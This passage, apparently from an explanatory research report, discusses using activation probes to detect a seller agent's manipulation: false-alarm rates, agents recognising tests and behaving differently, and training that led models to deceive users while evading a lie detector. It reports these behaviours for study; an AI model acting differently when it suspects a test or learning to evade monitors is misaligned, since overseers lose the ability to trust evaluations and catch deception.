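| 0.01% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

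If half of the conversations in an experiment are manipulative, about 99% of the alarms raised by the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will be correct. In the larger set, where manipulation is much rarer, more than nine in ten of the same detector's alarms would be false.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, a researcher would have to test about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. These should include many in which a seller truthfully mentions another buyer, because a detector that rarely flags conversations about recipes may still often flag honest conversations between estate agents and buyers.

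If a second detector with the same error rates examined all 1,094 conversations flagged at the 1% rate, it would keep about 90 of the manipulative ones and 10 of the others, assuming the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two probes trained on the same activations and labels would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a person or a model with access to the diary would be a better second check.

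### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that realises the sale is an experiment may behave more honestly than usual, or treat the lie as part of a game. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the models were asked to identify the tests, these results don't show whether they would think about being tested unprompted.

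An agent may recognize something without revealing it, so searching its replies for signs of recognition isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probes' readings were nearly useless for predicting which replies would show it. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the probes may have partly detected differences in subject and style.

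Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and co-authors in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Hua and co-authors, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then changed its activations to make it behave as it would with real users. The seller experiment could also use Hua and co-authors' method. If steering the agent away from representations of testing makes it invent more rivals, the original experiment underestimated how often it lies.

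Random assignment helps if the agent is equally suspicious in every condition, because the difference between hurried and unhurried buyers will still be informative, although the overall rate of lying may be too low. Conversations with reversed effects are the greatest risk because they could seem contrived, so the researcher should check whether the agent recognises the test more often in them. Comparisons with real sales should use conversations written by the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript seemed depended on which model wrote it.

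### Training against a probe

A company with a working probe might train its agent to keep the probe's readings low. The agent could learn either to stop manipulating people or to manipulate them in ways the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found both outcomes for lying. They used an activation-based lie detector to help decide which answers a model should learn to prefer. Training penalised lies the detector caught and rewarded lies it missed more than truthful answers.

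Some versions of the training produced models that deceived users in more than 85% of their answers while evading the detector, while others produced mostly honest models. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more lies, when the training kept the model close to an honest starting point, and when the model had less opportunity to try new answers. The experiments used small models and lies that contradicted facts in the prompt, so it isn't clear how well these conditions would prevent subtler manipulation by a stronger agent.

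It is safest to keep the probe out of the seller's training and use it only for testing. After any further training, the researcher should repeat the whole experiment, including the comparison with the diary, because a lower reading could mean either fewer lies or lies that the probe no longer detects. The same problem can arise even if the probe is not used in training. If a company tests many versions of an agent and releases the one with the lowest readings, it may select the version that is best at escaping detection.
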